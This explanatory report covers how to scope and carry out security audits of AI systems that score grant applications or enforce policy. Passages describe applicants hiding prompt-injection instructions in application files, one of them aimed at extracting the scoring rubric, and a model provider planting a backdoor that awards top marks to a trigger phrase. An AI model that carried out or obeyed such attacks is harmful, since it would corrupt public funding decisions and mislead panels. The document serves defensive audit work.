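# Security audits of AI governance systems: what they cover and what they do not establish

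## What is audited, and what a security audit is

A public agency that funds research may receive thousands of applications, and some agencies now want a large language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text) to score them before a human panel decides. Using a model this way gives outsiders and insiders new ways to influence where public money goes. A security audit is a structured examination of a system for such openings, carried out against stated criteria and threats and ending in a reported conclusion. The auditor asks whether particular attackers, such as an applicant, a member of staff or a hosting company, could read, change or disrupt the system. The conclusion applies only to the parts, versions, attackers and kinds of test that the auditor included, which together make up the scope of the audit.

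### The parts of a grant-scoring system

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design in which software prepares an evaluation and a human panel makes the funding decision. Applicants send PDFs, Word files, LaTeX source or web forms, and the intake software converts each into plain text. This step can be risky because a PDF can hold metadata, comments and white text on a white page that no human reader sees. The software removes the invisible content and records anything suspicious. It also stores a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) of both the original and the cleaned version.

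The software gives the model one long input containing the agency's instructions, the scoring rubric (the criteria and how to award points on them), and then the application. A working system may also add passages from stored reference material, such as the text of the funding call or the eligibility rules. The agency may run the model on its own machines, or a commercial provider may run it, in which case a second organisation handles the applications.

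The model returns a score on each criterion, a written justification, a note of where it was uncertain, and pointers to passages that deserve a closer look. Panel members read this output next to the original application on a reviewer's screen. Logs record which file arrived and the model's input and output. The system also includes the people who decide. In Bicakci's design, they record their decision separately from the model's output and log their disagreements with its scores.

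Only one of these parts is a language model, and the rest are ordinary software, files and people. An attacker can target any of them, and one who can edit the rubric needs no skill with language models.

This kind of system, which advises a person or body that makes the final decision, is called a decision-support system. Whether the term fits depends on how people use the output, which can change even if the software doesn't. According to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026), CRANE, a research network funded by the UK's public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), used AI to reject half of the applications to a cybersecurity funding call before any human saw them. After academics protested, the network committed to redoing the review, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*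 (2026) reported. Two weeks before the story broke, UKRI had announced a much more cautious retrospective trial, which would compare AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people had made. For the rejected half of the CRANE applications, the software's output was the decision. An auditor who assumed that a panel would catch a manipulated score would have been wrong about those applications, because no panel saw them before they were rejected.

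### Two uses of "AI governance system"

In one use of the phrase, an AI governance system is a decision-support system that helps to govern an organisation or a public programme. The grant system is one example. *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* (Graham, 2026) describes another, which the US Transportation Department uses to screen research grant applicants for links to potential adversaries. The US housing department, HUD, planned a similar tool for money it has already handed out. According to *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending* (FedScoop, 2026), the tool would analyse every check that a grant recipient writes.

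In the other use, the phrase means software that enforces policy on other AI systems. For example, a gateway might stop staff from sending personal data to an outside model, or block an AI agent from making a payment above a set limit.

Someone who corrupts a grant-scoring system puts bad advice in front of a panel, which may or may not follow it. If someone disables a policy gateway, every AI system behind it keeps working without the limit it enforced. An auditor of the gateway therefore has to look for ways into it and also for ways around it, such as a second connection to the model that nobody routed through the gateway.

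### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify harms to a system by the property they affect: confidentiality, integrity or availability. US federal law uses the same three properties. Ross and Swanson's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* bases the federal rating scheme on them. An agency rates each system by its concern for these properties and by how a compromise would affect the agency's assets and operations.

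Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. It fails in the grant system if a contractor copies the scoring rubric and sells it to applicants, who can then tailor their proposals to the model instead of showing the merit of their research.

Integrity means that nobody can improperly change or destroy the information, and that its origin can be proved. It fails if an insider raises a score after the model returns it and before the panel sees it.

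Availability means people can access the system and its information when they need to. It fails if, for example, someone floods the intake with junk files just before a deadline so that honest applicants cannot submit.

Confidentiality can make integrity harder to check. A rejected applicant has good reason to ask for evidence that the agency used the rubric it had approved, even though the agency has good reason to keep its model and rubric secret. Bicakci proposes remote attestation, a signed hardware report showing which software was started on a distant machine. An outside verifier can use the report to confirm that the approved model and rubric were in place without reading either.

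None of the three properties concerns the quality of the scores. Bicakci states that a poorly trained model, consistently applied, will produce poor evaluations that still pass every attestation check. Score quality has to be tested separately, and the results so far are modest. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Yusuf (2026) had six models score 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils and compared the results with the original human scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two scorers put the applications in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The best model's average correlation with individual reviewers was 0.19, compared with 0.24 between reviewers. Its correlation with individual panel members was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members. Yusuf suggests that such scores might replace one reviewer or help identify the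 weakest proposals early, but finds them too weak for the final panel stage. All six models can be downloaded by anyone and have at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may well do better.

### Audits, tests and certificates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *security audit* as an "independent review and examination of a system's records and activities". The audit is meant to judge whether the system's controls are adequate, check compliance with security policy, detect breaches and recommend changes. A control is a measure, such as a password rule or a log that nobody can edit, meant to prevent, detect or limit a security failure. The definition does not require the auditor to attack the system. Nor does "independent" rule out internal audits, which NIST's *audit* entry allows and which an organisation conducts itself or hires an outsider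 to conduct on its behalf.

Several other activities go by similar names, and suppliers and buyers can easily confuse them.

| Activity | What happens | What the grant agency would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit | An auditor examines the system against stated criteria and threats | Whether the controls in scope meet the criteria |
| Penetration test | Authorised testers try to break in, within agreed limits | Which routes into its servers, accounts or network worked for the testers |
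| Red teaming | A team plays an adversary with a goal and chooses its own methods | Whether, for example, the team could get a worthless proposal to the top of the ranking, and whether staff noticed |
| Certification | A certifying body compares an organisation or product with a published standard | That whatever the certificate covers met the standard when the body looked |
| Model audit | Evaluators study the model's behaviour, abilities and capacity for harm | How the model responds to ordinary and to hostile applications |
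| Audit of governance practices | An auditor reads policies and records and checks who is responsible for what | Whether, for example, anyone has the job of approving changes to the rubric |

The entries in the table overlap in practice. A security audit may include a penetration test as part of its evidence, and "red teaming" in AI often has a narrower meaning than in the table: trying to make a model produce output that its developer wants to prevent. A certificate or a SOC 2 report (an accountant's opinion on a service company's controls) can mislead a buyer most easily, because the part of the supplier it covers may not include the product being sold.

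*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on who should audit the developers of advanced AI, separates three kinds of audit by subject. Governance audits use mostly documents to examine the developer's procedures and structures, including how it identifies risks, assigns responsibilities and handles data. Security audits examine the systems that keep unauthorised people away from the developer's technology and data, including physical security. Model audits examine the model itself, either through its inputs and outputs or with access to its internal workings.

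Governance audits, security audits and model evaluations require different people. Stein and colleagues think a private market under public oversight could handle governance and security audits efficiently, because other industries have long experience with both. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internals.

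This scheme fits a grant agency poorly for two reasons. First, it concerns the companies that build models and leaves out audits of products, so it doesn't cover a system that an agency has assembled around someone else's model. Second, Stein and colleagues place adversarial testing, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, under model audits rather than security audits. An auditor could therefore complete a security audit in their sense by inspecting accounts, networks and buildings, without submitting any hostile documents to the model. That division is reasonable for a company guarding its model from theft, but bad for a grant agency, because the application is the one part of the input that every applicant controls. If the agency buys its server checks from one firm and relies on the model provider's own evaluations for the rest, quite possibly nobody will test the combined system.

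*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes another three-part scheme, which gets closer to the deployed system. It consists of governance audits of the provider, model audits before release, and application audits of whatever others build on the model. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) describes an application audit as a continuous check on whether the application's intended functions are ethical and legal, and on its effects over time. Such an audit would suit the concerns about politicisation and the effect on small grant recipients that housing and technology experts raised with FedScoop about the HUD tool. But those harms can occur without an attacker, and an application audit need not consider one. A security audit of a deployed grant system therefore has to combine work that both schemes separate.

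### A "comprehensive security audit" of three documents

Many activities have similar names, so the term "security audit" is a weak guide to what was examined, and adding "comprehensive" does not make it clearer. For example, *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports a "comprehensive security audit" of three AI governance frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the European Union's checklist for trustworthy AI. These frameworks are documents that advise organisations on how to manage the risks of AI, and do not belong to either of the two kinds of AI governance system.

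Five researchers read the documents line by line. Each worked alone, noting every recommendation that could weaken security or expose sensitive data if an organisation followed it as written. They then compared notes, discarded items they could not agree on, and rated the rest for probability and severity. Their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic that allows for chance agreement) between 0.84 and 0.90. Four industry experts judged a subset, with priority given to the most severe items, and a finding stood only if at least three of them supported it.

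The audit found 136 concerns, 78 of them in the NIST framework, 30 in the UK toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The most common root cause, behind 60 of the concerns, was an under-defined process, meaning that a document sets a task without enough detail to do it securely. The main conclusion is that an organisation can comply with these frameworks and still be insecure. This is plausible and unsurprising, since the UK toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be security standards, as the paper concedes.

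Its percentages are less reliable. The paper reports that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 percent of risks unaddressed, but later gives 56.41 percent for the same measure. It defines this measure as the share of concerns that the readers rated high or extremely high, which by its own counts for NIST (49 of 78) is 63 percent. None of these figures measures how many risks any organisation had left open, because the study assumed flawless implementation and did not examine any organisation's controls. It also did not test any deployed system, for example by sending a hostile file to a model or trying a stolen password. An agency that follows all three frameworks therefore could not use the study's 136 concerns to judge how secure its own intake software is.

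## Setting the boundary and listing the threats

Before testing, an auditor has to decide which parts of the system to examine and which attackers to consider. The second choice produces a threat model, a list of who might attack, what they can reach, what they want and which harms count. These choices limit every later finding. For instance, a tester who never gets an account on the panel's review site can't discover that one panel member can edit another's scores.

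A sensible order is to inventory the components, draw how data moves between them, mark where control passes from one party to another, list what is worth protecting and then the attackers, derive the threats, and write down what the audit will leave out and why. *AI Threats*, a No Starch Press textbook chapter on securing AI systems, uses a similar sequence and also leaves the threats until late. Auditors who begin with threats are likely to list the ones they already worry about, which for an AI system are usually threats to the model.

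### Components, data flows and trust boundaries

The inventory gives each component's version, so that a later reader can tell whether the agency is still running the system that the auditor examined. Some suppliers provide an AI bill of materials, a structured list of everything in the product. In the grant-scoring design by Bicakci, the agency publishes a signed manifest with hashes of the approved model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software that runs the model. An auditor could start the inventory from this manifest, but would need to add the panel's screen and the intake software, which opens every applicant's file.

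General checklists can leave similar gaps. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US research organisation MITRE, divides a system into four elements: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the AI platform (operating system and application software), the model, and the AI data. It describes this set as comprehensive, but "AI data" covers only data for training and tuning, which leaves no obvious place for a grant application or a rubric, let alone a panel member. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* suits the grant system better because it tells teams to map how the software builds its prompts, where outside data comes in and where a human approves something.

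The next step is to draw a data-flow diagram, which in its basic form has four kinds of element: processes, data stores, the flows between them, and external entities (outside people or systems). In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) drew one for a small company whose product resembles a grant intake. The product uses language models to read customers' emails and PDF attachments, and writes market reports from them. Even for this modest product, the diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

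The auditor then marks the trust boundaries, the places where data passes from one party's control to another's. No Starch Press treats the user's side as low-trust, since an attacker may already control it, the interface that receives requests as medium-trust, and the model and databases behind it as high-trust. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) maps the threats facing a language-model healthcare assistant onto eight security boundaries and treats every flow across a boundary as a possible route of attack. In the grant system, data crosses a boundary when an applicant uploads a file, when the agency sends that file to a hosting company, when a supplier delivers the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and when scores reach the panel.

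Bicakci's diagram has one main boundary, drawn around an enclave, a part of the computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the hosting company cannot read it. The enclave protects against the host but not against the applicant, whose text has to go in and becomes part of the same input as the agency's instructions and rubric. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model does not receive data and instructions through separate channels, and that attackers exploit this by placing instructions in the data. The boundary between the agency's words and the applicant's therefore falls within a single input, and the hardware does not enforce it.

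### What to protect, and from whom

The grant system's assets include the rubric, the model, the scores, the logs, the unpublished research ideas in the applications, and the agency's ability to accept files right up to the deadline. Microsoft recommends adding less traditional assets, such as user trust and the correctness of responses.

If an audit lists correctness as an asset, a wrong score counts as a failure even if nobody attacked the system. Two of the main reference documents have narrower scopes. Vassilev and colleagues leave out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary, and Kressel and colleagues leave out fairness and reliability. Including or excluding correctness is defensible, but the auditor has to record the choice, because applicants who hear that the system passed a security audit may well assume that somebody checked the scores.

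The list should state each attacker's aim and level of access. NIST's current taxonomy, written by Vassilev and colleagues and published in March 2025, provides useful terms for describing access. An attacker of a generative model may control some of its training data, send it queries, alter documents that it will read, or control the model itself. Attackers also differ in knowledge, from almost none to full knowledge of the model's internals.

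In these terms, an applicant controls a document that the model will read and knows little about the model. Whether the applicant can also query the model depends on which one the agency chooses. If anybody can download it, the applicant can test drafts on a copy before applying, lacking only the agency's rubric and prompt.

Bicakci's public manifest could help an applicant identify the model. Anyone who hashes the same file in the same way gets the same result, so an applicant could hash popular downloadable models until one matched the manifest. The agency could prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the hash and giving that value only to the auditor.

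Insider threats are harder to describe because much of what insiders might do wrong looks like their normal work. A programme officer with permission to edit the rubric can reword a criterion to favour a friend's field, and the log will record an authorised change. For a policy gateway, the most likely attackers may be ordinary employees who find the limits annoying and want to get round them.

### Bicakci's four principals and six threats

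Bicakci names four principals, the parties with a role in the system:

- The applicant submits a proposal, wants a high score and knows that the agency uses AI.
- The agency runs the evaluation, wants results that it can defend, and keeps the model and rubric confidential.
- The model provider supplies the weights and the computers that run them. An agency that runs its own model fills this role itself.
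- The auditor or appeal board checks that a particular evaluation took place as the agency claims, sometimes on behalf of an aggrieved applicant.

The paper then lists six threats. It treats them quite differently, as the table shows.

| Threat | What happens | What the design does | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant gaming | An applicant writes to the model's known biases or favourite keywords | Leaves it mainly to policy: the agency keeps the model and rubric secret, and the enclave helps it do so | Working out the model's preferences from many funding outcomes |
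| Prompt injection | An applicant hides instructions in white text, metadata, comments or lookalike characters | Reduces it: the intake software strips common hiding places and records anything suspicious | Hiding methods that the cleaning rules don't cover |
| Later tampering with output | An insider changes a score after the model has produced it | Addresses it: the enclave signs the output, so a change breaks the signature | Misuse of the signing key outside the enclave |
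| Wrong model or rubric | Someone runs an unapproved version, by mistake or on purpose | Addresses it: a signed hardware report no longer matches the manifest | An error or a bad entry in the manifest |
| Altered input | The model reads a version of the application with damaging passages removed | Addresses it: the system records hashes of the original and the cleaned text | A compromise of the intake log |
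| Breach by the infrastructure operator | A hosting company reads the model, the rubric or the work in progress | Reduces it: the hardware encrypts the enclave's memory | Attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use |

The design provides a way to detect each of the three threats it addresses, but detection requires human work. If an insider changes a score, the signature no longer matches, but the panel will still see the false score unless its screen checks signatures. Without that check, the change may be discovered only if someone appeals.

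The check on the model and rubric depends on the manifest, which the agency may maintain. Bicakci calls this a conflict of interest and would prefer an independent body to maintain the manifest. An agency that approved a slanted rubric and put its hash in the manifest would pass every check.

The protection against altered input needs the most care from an auditor. Bicakci lists five checks that any outside party can perform. One confirms that the original file is the one the agency holds, but none recreates the cleaned text from that file. Bicakci expects an auditor to verify the cleaning step, but the intake software runs outside the enclave, so the hardware report doesn't cover it. The auditor would need to run a trusted copy of that software on the original file and compare the resulting hash with the one on record. Bicakci also describes this threat only as the removal of passages that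 would have lowered a score. An insider could use the same weakness to hurt an applicant by deleting their best result, and the audit should include that case.

The list of attackers has gaps too. It includes the hosting company, which is not listed as a principal, but omits the model provider and the auditor, which are. A provider could supply a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen phrase, such as giving top marks to any proposal that contains the phrase. The agency would approve the model, its hash would enter the manifest, and every later check would confirm that the approved model had run. All six threats also concern confidentiality or integrity, not availability, so an auditor who adopted the list unchanged would not check what happens if someone floods the intake on deadline day.

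### What threat catalogues contribute

Auditors rarely list threats from scratch. Many use STRIDE, an old Microsoft checklist whose letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). For each element of the data-flow diagram, the auditor asks which of the six could happen there. For example, an auditor who considers tampering in the flow that carries scores to the panel will arrive at Bicakci's third threat.

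More specific catalogues now exist for AI systems. MITRE maintains ATLAS, which organises attacks into tactics (the attacker's immediate purposes) and techniques (the ways to achieve them). According to Kressel and colleagues, ATLAS draws on attacks observed in the real world and on realistic demonstrations by security researchers. The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It leaves attacks on the underlying computers to conventional security catalogues, so an auditor who used it alone would have no entry for a stolen administrator password.

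These catalogues can reveal gaps in a threat model. *From Models to Services* (2026), which compares several of them, lists an ATLAS technique in which the attacker gets a model to reveal its hidden instructions. In the grant system, an applicant might bury text in the application telling the model to copy the rubric into its written justification. The justification leaves the enclave, and if the score report sent to applicants includes it, the rubric could leave too. Bicakci's argument that applicants cannot exploit a model and rubric that never leave the enclave would then no longer cover the rubric. ATLAS also lists denial of service and deliberately running up a victim's computing costs, so checking the threat model against it would have exposed the missing availability threats.

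The result still depends on the method and on who applies it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed for AI to the small company's system and compared the results with a standard list of ten risks for language-model applications, compiled by the security community OWASP. The methods found different threats and gave limited help with the software supply chain and human problems.

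Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, measured such differences more directly. They gave two tools the diagrams of a practice banking application that had been deliberately built with 63 flaws. Microsoft's long-established tool, which uses STRIDE, produced threats matching 35 of the flaws and missed all 10 in the AI customer-support feature. Their own tool, which uses a language model and several catalogues, matched 46 from a data-flow diagram alone, and 58 after they added project documents and merged two sets of results. Adamov and colleagues were testing their own product on only two applications, and their measure does not penalise irrelevant threats. Still, the older tool missed every AI flaw, which is a good reason not to rely on a conventional checklist for a system that includes a language model.

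A grant agency cannot learn who its attackers are from a threat catalogue. *TRACE* (2026) criticises STRIDE on this point, because its categories do not identify the actor or show whether the action was authorised. ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy are more detailed, but they describe what general kinds of attacker can do. They have no entry for an applicant's former supervisor who sits on the panel, or for a programme officer with a friend in the field. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on what the system is used for.

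Applicant gaming shows what local knowledge adds. Bicakci considers the remaining risk limited because working out the model's preferences from funding outcomes takes many evaluations. A researcher who applies once a year will never collect enough. But a large university's research office may see several hundred applications and their score reports in every round, and a consultant who writes proposals for many clients may see more. Both could compare the wording of high-scoring and low-scoring proposals without breaking any rule. The agency can find these attackers by using its own records to count the applications that pass through each institution. It can find others in past misconduct cases, staff permissions, supplier contracts and panel members' declared interests.

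### A coverage table for the grant system

After identifying the threats, the auditor decides which to examine and records the rest as exclusions, each with a reason. Readers need these reasons to judge the remaining risk. They can take some reassurance if a threat was excluded because another firm tested it in March, but if it was excluded because the hosting contract forbids testing, the risk is unchanged. The agency should also name the person who accepted each exclusion, since the agency and its applicants will bear the consequences.

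A table with components as rows and attackers as columns makes the result easy to check. The table below is for an imaginary audit of Bicakci's system. Each cell shows how the auditor examined whether that attacker could read, change or disrupt that component. "Tested" means someone tried the attack on the running system. "Reviewed" means someone assessed it from designs, settings or code. "Excluded" means the auditor left it out and recorded a reason, and "not considered" means nobody raised it.

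| Component | Applicant | Agency staff | Hosting company | Outside criminal | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake software | Tested | Reviewed | Reviewed | Tested | Not considered |
| Rubric and prompt | Reviewed | Tested | Reviewed | Reviewed | Not considered |
| Model in its enclave | Tested | Tested | Excluded | Reviewed | Not considered |
| Signed output and logs | Reviewed | Tested | Reviewed | Reviewed | Not considered |
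| Panel's screen | Tested | Reviewed | Reviewed | Tested | Not considered |

Each cell stands for a specific test. For the applicant and the intake software, testers uploaded files with hidden text. For agency staff and the signed output, they changed a score after signing and checked whether anyone noticed. The excluded cell concerns a hosting company that tries to infer the model's secrets from timing or power use. The recorded reason for excluding it is that the test needs specialist equipment the audit firm doesn't have.

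Bicakci's own security analysis is a theoretical argument about a proposed design, and none of it was tested. This is normal for a design paper, but a supplier could easily cite the paper as if someone had attacked a working system and failed.

An auditor cannot normally mark a cell "not considered", because writing anything in a cell requires considering it. The table here has a column for the model provider only because someone other than the auditor read the original version, which had four attackers, and asked about a fifth. That person might be a rejected applicant's lawyer or a member of the agency's board. Showing the table to such people before testing begins takes little effort, and they can ask for a missing column while there is still time to fill it.

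### Why "95% coverage" depends on the list

The original table, without the model provider, had five components and four attackers, so 20 cells. The auditor tested 8 of them, reviewed 11 and excluded 1. A press release could truthfully report 95% coverage by counting both tests and reviews, although the auditor tested only 40% of the cells.

Adding the model provider brings the table to 25 cells. The auditor has still examined only 19, so coverage drops to 76%, although the system's security has not changed. Each overlooked attacker, once listed, adds one unexamined cell for every component. An auditor paid to produce a high figure therefore has an incentive to list few attackers.

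Other choices also change the coverage figure. If the auditor drops the excluded cell from the count, on the grounds that it was never part of the audit, coverage becomes 19 out of 19, or 100%. If only tests on the running system count, coverage is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and including the model provider makes it 8 out of 25, or 32%. The same work thus gives five figures between 32% and 100%. All five give every cell equal weight, even though thousands of applicants can reach the intake software and one hosting company can reach the enclave.

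Adamov and colleagues could calculate a meaningful percentage because the practice application came with a known set of 63 flaws. Real systems come with no such list, and the researchers note that there is no theoretical limit to the number of valid threats one could list for a system. A percentage from a real audit therefore always refers to a list that somebody chose.

Published catalogues help by providing a list of threats that the auditor did not write, but someone still has to choose which threats to count and which to exclude. Gray Swan AI sells security products and testing for AI. Its *MITRE ATLAS Coverage Map* (2026) reports direct coverage of 13 of 14 ATLAS tactics (93%) and 83% of "key techniques", a figure that depends on which techniques count as key. The products cover 6 of the 14 additions about AI agents that ATLAS received in October 2025 (43%). The map excludes conventional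 security and infrastructure, which is reasonable for a company that specialises in AI. A grant agency that bought the products because of the 93% figure would still need someone else to examine its hosting company and staff accounts.

The catalogue also keeps changing. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. Any figure given as a percentage of ATLAS therefore needs the version number next to it.

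Even a cell marked "tested" can represent very different amounts of work. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) discusses this problem for ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. Security teams often colour a technique green when they have some rule for detecting it, but an attacker can usually carry out the technique in several distinct ways. Feffer proposes counting those ways, so a team whose rules detect two out of eight reports 2/8. An auditor could do the same for the applicant and the intake software. Bicakci mentions four places to hide instructions, so a tester who tried only white text should write "tested, 1 of 4" in the cell.

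## Checking software, suppliers, access and records

Auditors check the ordinary software in a grant-scoring system much as they would a payroll system. They read settings and code, try to break in, compare user accounts with a list of the people who should have them, and find out whether staff can restore the system after a disaster. Much of the software comes from outside suppliers and needs separate checks.

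### Reviews, break-in attempts and recovery tests

For a configuration review, the agency gives the auditor read-only access to the settings of its servers, network and cloud accounts. The auditor compares these settings with a published baseline or the agency's own rules. Typical problems are a folder of applications that anyone on the internet can open, or an administrator who can log in with only a password. For a code review, the auditor receives the source code, runs tools that search for common mistakes, and reads the riskiest parts by hand. In the grant system, the riskiest parts are the PDF converter, the code that joins the application to the rubric, and the code that saves scores.

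Reading the code can reveal flaws that an outsider would probably never find, such as a forgotten web address that lets anyone overwrite a score. But the conclusion covers only the code the auditor read, and the server may be running something else. To check, the auditor can build the program from the reviewed code and compare its hash with that of the program in use, provided the build produces an identical file every time.

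Before a penetration test, the agency gives written permission that specifies which addresses and accounts testers may attack, the dates, and any forbidden methods, such as flooding the intake server with traffic during a live funding call. It may also supply test accounts for an applicant, a panel member and an administrator. The testers map what they can reach, try known weaknesses, and use any access they gain to go further, for example from the intake server to the score database. If they get in, the agency can reproduce their route and close it. A failed attempt shows only that these testers did not find a way in with the accounts and the two weeks they were given.

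For an account check, the auditor exports a list of accounts and permissions from each system, and asks the agency who works there and what each person's job requires. Comparing the lists reveals accounts without an owner, shared passwords, and bad combinations of rights, such as permission to both edit the rubric and approve the edit. The auditor should also ask for a list of access tokens, the long strings of characters that let software log in without a password, because staff easily forget them. The check shows who could do what on the day of the export, but not whether anyone misused those rights.

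Backups need a restoration test, since a completion message shows only that a program wrote a file. The auditor picks a date, asks staff to rebuild the system on a spare machine, and times them. The grant system's intake software records a hash of every application, so the auditor can easily check the restored files against those hashes.

To test incident response, the auditor takes the agency's plan and contact list and stages an event. For example, they might tell staff on a Friday evening that somebody has altered forty scores, then check whether anyone on duty can lock the account, identify the altered scores, and postpone Monday's panel. A good result shows only that these people handled this scenario, but it is still much better evidence than a well-written plan.

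### A departed reviewer's account

Suppose the agency's policy is to close a reviewer's account within one day of the reviewer leaving the panel. To assess the design of this control, the auditor reads the policy, checks that someone is assigned to close accounts and is told when reviewers leave, and perhaps watches one closure. This shows that the control would work if staff followed it.

The auditor has to check separately whether staff followed the rule on closing accounts, by comparing the date each reviewer left with the time the system logged the account's closure over a stated period, such as January to September. If a reviewer left on 31 March and their account stayed open until 14 May, a person with no role in the programme could read applications and perhaps change scores for 44 days. An auditor who looked only at the account list in October would miss this, because the account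 would already be closed.

The auditor should not get the list of departures from the people who close the accounts, since they can list only the departures they heard about. The personnel department's list may also be incomplete, because panel members are often outside academics who were never on the payroll. The auditor may therefore have to reconstruct the list from meeting records and invitation letters.

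Auditors often check a sample of cases, which can miss many problems when the numbers are small. If 40 reviewers left and the agency closed 4 of their accounts late, a random sample of 10 would miss all four about 30% of the time. Auditors have little reason to sample here, since a short program can compare the departure and account closure dates for all 40 reviewers.

The same distinction applies to SOC 2 reports. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. A supplier that says it "has SOC 2" may mean either type.

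### How malicious code got into LiteLLM in March 2026

A grant system may contain a few thousand lines of the agency's own code and hundreds of packages written by other people. The auditor therefore asks for a list of every package and its version (a software bill of materials) and compares it with databases of known flaws. This check finds flaws that have already been reported, but not malicious code that someone has just added to a package.

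LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program send requests to more than a hundred language models through one interface. Organisations also run it as a gateway to control how their staff and software use models, so it can form part of either kind of AI governance system. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers bypassed the project's normal release process on 24 March and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install packages.

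The attackers seem to have got in through a security tool. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by the company's two most senior executives, traced the attack to Trivy, a scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code to look for flaws. LiteLLM's build system installed whatever version of Trivy was newest, and by then other people had tampered with it. The build system also ran every step in one shared environment, where any program, including the scanner, could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The attackers used those passwords to publish.

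The malware searched each machine for passwords and keys, including those for cloud accounts, databases and remote logins. It encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an official-looking address that did not belong to the project. The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) adds that the malware could spread across clusters of servers and install permanent backdoors. The malware was discovered because the package crashed inside a programmer's code editor.

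FutureSearch, the company that first reported the malware to PyPI, describes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) how the owner's account closed the public warning on LiteLLM's project page as "not planned" and hundreds of bots buried the discussion in spam. An agency that relied on that page for news would have had trouble learning that anything was wrong.

LiteLLM says that the two versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's account is more believable because it received the first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, when a 40-minute exposure would already have ended. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that more than 2,500 organizations and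 430,000 automated build pipelines were exposed. CloudSEK did not confirm that each was a victim.

### Which checks would have caught it

A configuration review of LiteLLM's build system could have found all three weaknesses, because the unpinned scanner, the shared environment and the stored passwords were visible in its settings. Someone reading LiteLLM's source code would have found nothing, because the attackers never changed the public code. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification at the time, during a public dispute over Delve, a company that helps clients obtain such certificates.

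An agency that used LiteLLM could have protected itself without knowing any of this. The simplest protection is a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of each package so that the installer refuses anything else. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version. Customers who used the project's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs) were not affected, because the image fixed its package versions. An auditor should check that the lock file contains hashes, since one common Python command, `pip freeze`, lists versions without them. Lock files also need occasional updates, and an engineer who updated one at eleven that morning would have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one.

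The agency can cover that case with a cooldown, which means setting its installer to ignore any package less than, say, three days old, in the hope that somebody else will find the malware first. The programmer Willison (2026) called this probably the best defence available. However, a cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the agency exempts them, as some update tools do by default.

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process with isolated environments, began signing its container images and adopted short-lived publishing credentials. On 21 October attackers got malware into another release, version 1.107.0. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives an unusually frank account of how a sensible set of controls failed in operation:

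- On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
- On 10 October, an attacker used the key and found a token on the platform that belonged to the owner of all the company's code. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.
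- Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get fixes out faster, so any two engineers could release a version. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

An auditor who examined the release rule in September would have found a strong design. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to ask which keys were marked for revocation and when each was revoked, the same test as for the departed reviewer's account. Wang points out that the owner's token would have let the attacker switch off the approval rule anyway.

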